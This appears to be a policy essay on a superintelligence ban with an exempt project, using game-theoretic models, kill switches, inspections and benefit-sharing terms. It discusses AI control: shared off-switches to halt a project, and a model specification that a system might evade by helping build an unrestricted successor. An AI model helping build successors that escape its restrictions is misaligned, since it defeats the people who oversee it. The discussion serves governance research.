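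Malta's refusal would barely change u. The exempt project would be as dangerous to Malta whether or not it joined the treaty, so qL and uL nearly cancel out. Suppose a weak state like this has no programme of its own and its signature restrains nobody, but it is offered the same benefits as the ally, worth 3, and suffers the same status loss of 1. It gains from joining only if the chance of losing the benefits is below two-thirds. Even terror of superintelligence would give it no extra reason to sign. Capable states might therefore join for safety, while weak ones would bargain over benefits. The exception is a weak state that could host a large data centre for someone evading the ban.

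### Would fear of extinction be enough?

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, argues that a government that understood this would gain nothing by cheating, because its own people would die too, so it would sign a ban and help enforce it. It adds that these governments could deter a leader who disagreed by making clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives.

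The argument depends heavily on what leaders believe about the risk. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that some might gamble if they expected a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. On the ally's numbers, a government certain it could build superintelligence would find the gamble worth taking at any risk of catastrophe below about 11 per cent. It would go ahead if it put the risk at 5 per cent, but not if it put it at 20 per cent.

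If Anyone Builds It also points out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders do not want to die. But North Korea did build them, so its example suggests that leaders avoid suicide, not that they avoid building something dangerous they expect to control.

The precedent for enforcement is the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. The strike was not a lasting solution, since Iran's parliament was debating withdrawal from the NPT the next year.

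**Pausing without certainty.** Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to show that states might pause out of self-interest even if they think a catastrophe is far from certain. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win later, and safely. A state whose rival is pausing should pause too if

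C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/0.15 − 1

C is the harm from a catastrophe, measured against the value of a safe win. W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing. P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and B is the extra speed from racing.

Suppose two states are evenly matched, with W at 1 and B at 1.5, one of the settings Roussel and colleagues plot. If its rival pauses, each state should pause too as long as a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If its rival races, it should pause only if a catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between these thresholds, each state prefers to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. If the loser could expect 30 per cent of the value of winning, W would fall to 0.7 and the lower threshold to about 0.8. A credible promise to share the benefits could therefore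 make it easier to agree on a pause.

Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make a pause harder. Two members of the group work with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, and cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and President Biden's executive order on AI that year. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Scher and colleagues judged later in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept a halt.

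The argument that any superintelligence built in the near future would kill everybody supports a ban without exemptions, because it applies equally to one built by an authorised consortium. A government that thought the danger negligible would not need a ban. An exemption appeals mainly to governments between these positions, which think a hurried project would be very dangerous and a careful one much less so. That view is reasonable, but it faces the problem Ball raised, that much of the evidence for it could come only from the exempt project.

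An equal ban would also suit the ally better on these numbers. Suppose the ally loses no status under such a ban and receives no benefits. Joining is then worth 4 − 100q, where q is the chance of catastrophe, now mostly from cheating. This is better than the best exemption in the table as long as q is below 4.5 per cent.

The best argument for an exemption may be that the leading state would refuse to sign without one. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race could gain from an equal treaty if it thought the risk of catastrophe high enough. As an illustration, suppose the treaty is worth 1 to that state, a safe win 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe zero. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5, or 0.96, so the state signs. If the risk is 10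 per cent, racing is worth 1.08, so it refuses.

The other side could then offer concessions, such as an exemption. But the purpose of the exemption would be to win the leader's consent, and outsiders would have little reason to regard it as a safety measure. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers have reached a similar understanding about AI.

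### Would a successful project keep its promises?

The NPT survived broken promises about disarmament because its members mainly wanted restraint from their neighbours. The nuclear powers also still needed other countries for trade, military bases and votes. A state with superintelligence might need much less from anyone. Finke notes that a good reputation is especially valuable as long as states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, but he is not sure these gains would continue.

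Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They identify two problems. First, a penalty large enough to deter a country today may be trivial once AI has made that country much richer and stronger. Second, even if a government makes a promise sincerely, its intentions may later change, because new leaders take office and power may change the leaders already there.

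Domestic law could help a little, for instance by requiring the president to consult Congress before using force, but it would need careful drafting. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict partly as combat lasting more than a week, and a first strike with AI-designed weapons might be over much sooner.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for agreeing to share power and resources before anyone knows who will win the race. A state should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. If a state values any share at the square root of its size, the guaranteed share is worth about 0.45 and the gamble only 0.2. After the race, the winner no longer has this reason to share.

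The same assumption gives some reason for optimism. To the winner, keeping everything would be worth 1 and keeping 80 per cent would be worth 0.89. The winner would gain fairly little by breaking its promise, so a modest moral or political reason to keep the promise might be enough. This would not apply to leaders who wanted dominance for its own sake, and rivals would find it hard to identify such leaders in advance.

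Patell and Guest think a credible promise would be very difficult to make if everyone is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Under more realistic uncertainty, they think a combination of partial measures might reassure rivals enough to prevent a war. Joining a treaty is a different decision, but it doesn't require d to be zero either. In the first case in the table, the ally joined even though it expected to lose half of its benefits.

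### Is there an equivalent of the nuclear umbrella?

A nuclear umbrella protects a country against a third party, as the American one protected West Germany against the Soviet Union. The exempt project's members could similarly defend outsiders against a rogue state building its own superintelligence, or give them AI to defend against cyberattacks.

But outsiders would also fear the project itself. They might fear an accident, or what its owners would do if it succeeded, and a security guarantee from the owners cannot protect outsiders from the owners themselves. Existing nuclear guarantees might also become less reliable. Lawfare treats it as an open question whether nuclear deterrence would survive artificial general intelligence.

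Forethought suggests that countries without leading AI projects should try to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to crush them. Patell and Guest discuss a similar idea, in which developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that sets out how it should behave. This resembles a security assurance enforced partly by the machine. They see several obstacles:

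- Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably.
- Other states could not easily check the promise, and anyone who controls the model could cheaply retrain it.
- The system might refuse to plan an attack but still invent technology that someone could use in one.
- It might help to build a successor that lacked the restriction.

A system could in principle refuse to help build any successor that lacks the same restriction. But that would make mistakes harder to correct, and someone could use the same method to entrench much worse principles.

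Forethought also recommends that such countries build factories, robots, batteries and chips, which the owner of a powerful AI would want. That gives them some bargaining power, at least until the owner can make these things itself. It also advises them to maintain a nuclear force that could survive a first strike, as Britain and France already do. Japan or Poland would have to build a bomb to follow this advice, so an AI bargain that left them feeling exposed could weaken the NPT.

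### Which terms would make the bargain safer to accept?

Providing benefits in advance would reduce d, because outsiders would keep what they had received even if later promises were broken. But Patell and Guest argue that advance benefits reveal little about a government's intentions, since an aggressive state would also provide them to keep its rivals quiet until it was ready to dominate them. Advance benefits also would not protect outsiders from what the provider might do later.

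The form of the benefit matters too. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish three kinds: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the profits. A provider can cut off access at any time, as the June 2026 order showed. It cannot easily take back chips or training it has already supplied, but these also help the recipient build its own frontier AI, which raises p. Money partly avoids both problems, though Clare and colleagues say it may not satisfy states that want to develop AI themselves or have a say in it. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* proposes to combine all of these aims with controls on dangerous capabilities, so it would face the same conflict.

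**Assets held abroad** would give the exempt state something to lose. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Money in escrow would work less well, because the United States could behave until it got the money back, and even a huge sum might become trivial after an AI boom. Patell and Guest speculate that prized historical artefacts might hold their value better. A strong enough state might also take its assets back by force, although it would have to attack the host and its original target at the same time.

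A shared off-switch would put similar pressure on the project itself. Tom Davidson suggests that American allies could hold kill switches and destroy US data centres if Washington withdrew their access to AI. The threat works only while the project still depends on those data centres. A holder could also use the switch by mistake or for blackmail. If nine governments each had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of using it wrongly, the chance that at least one did so would be about 9 per cent a year. If any two had to act together, the chance would fall to about 0.3 per cent, but a wronged government could no longer enforce the deal alone.

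A switch that paused the project without destroying anything would do less damage if used by mistake, and the United States might find it easier to accept. Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" more broadly, for all the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI on demand. They argue that even people who doubt the danger should want the ability to stop. Who could use the switch would also matter to outsiders, because one held only by the United States and China would not protect them from an agreement between the two.

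**Inspecting the exempt project** would depart from the NPT, which requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. The better model is the series of treaties under which Washington and Moscow checked each other's arsenals. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes these verification systems as centred on nuclear materials and delivery vehicles, which inspectors can count.

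Inspectors of an AI project would have to establish that its known systems were safe and that it had no hidden ones. Patell and Guest think both would be difficult. Finding hidden systems could mean tracking large numbers of chips throughout the United States, and studying known systems closely could teach inspectors how to build them. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends a smaller first step, in which the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and what their unreleased systems can do. Excluded states would need the same information to judge q for themselves. Inspectors could catch careless work and so reduce q, but they could not find out what the owners would do with a system that worked.

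Expiry dates help outsiders only if they come before the project succeeds. Finke recommends a five-year term, which is long compared with the roughly seven months by which he assumes American models lead Chinese ones, and the project could succeed within it. If the whole ban lapsed, everyone might race, and a threat to let that happen may not be credible. A treaty could instead let only the exemption lapse, so that the project had to stop unless a majority of the outside states voted to renew it. That would give those states regular leverage, although the smallpox laboratories show how easily holders can win extensions.

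**Open membership** would avoid creating a closed class of possessors like the NPT's. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses certification schemes, somewhat like Belfield's, in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The restrictions would give states a strong reason to join if both the United States and China took part, but certification would not give them a say over the exempt project. Hatz describes another proposal, NPT+, that would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, with rules on its use and shared benefits. She also reports the criticism that plans led by a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear regime did.

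Full membership, with votes, would do more to reduce the loss of status, and capable states might then see less need for rival programmes. It would also give more people the chance to steal the model and more governments the chance to block an urgent decision. Some votes could be limited to the largest risks, such as whether to begin the next training run, while staff handled day-to-day management. The United States would still have to accept being outvoted on the most important decisions. The consortium modelled on Intelsat avoids this by giving the United States 52 per cent of the shares.
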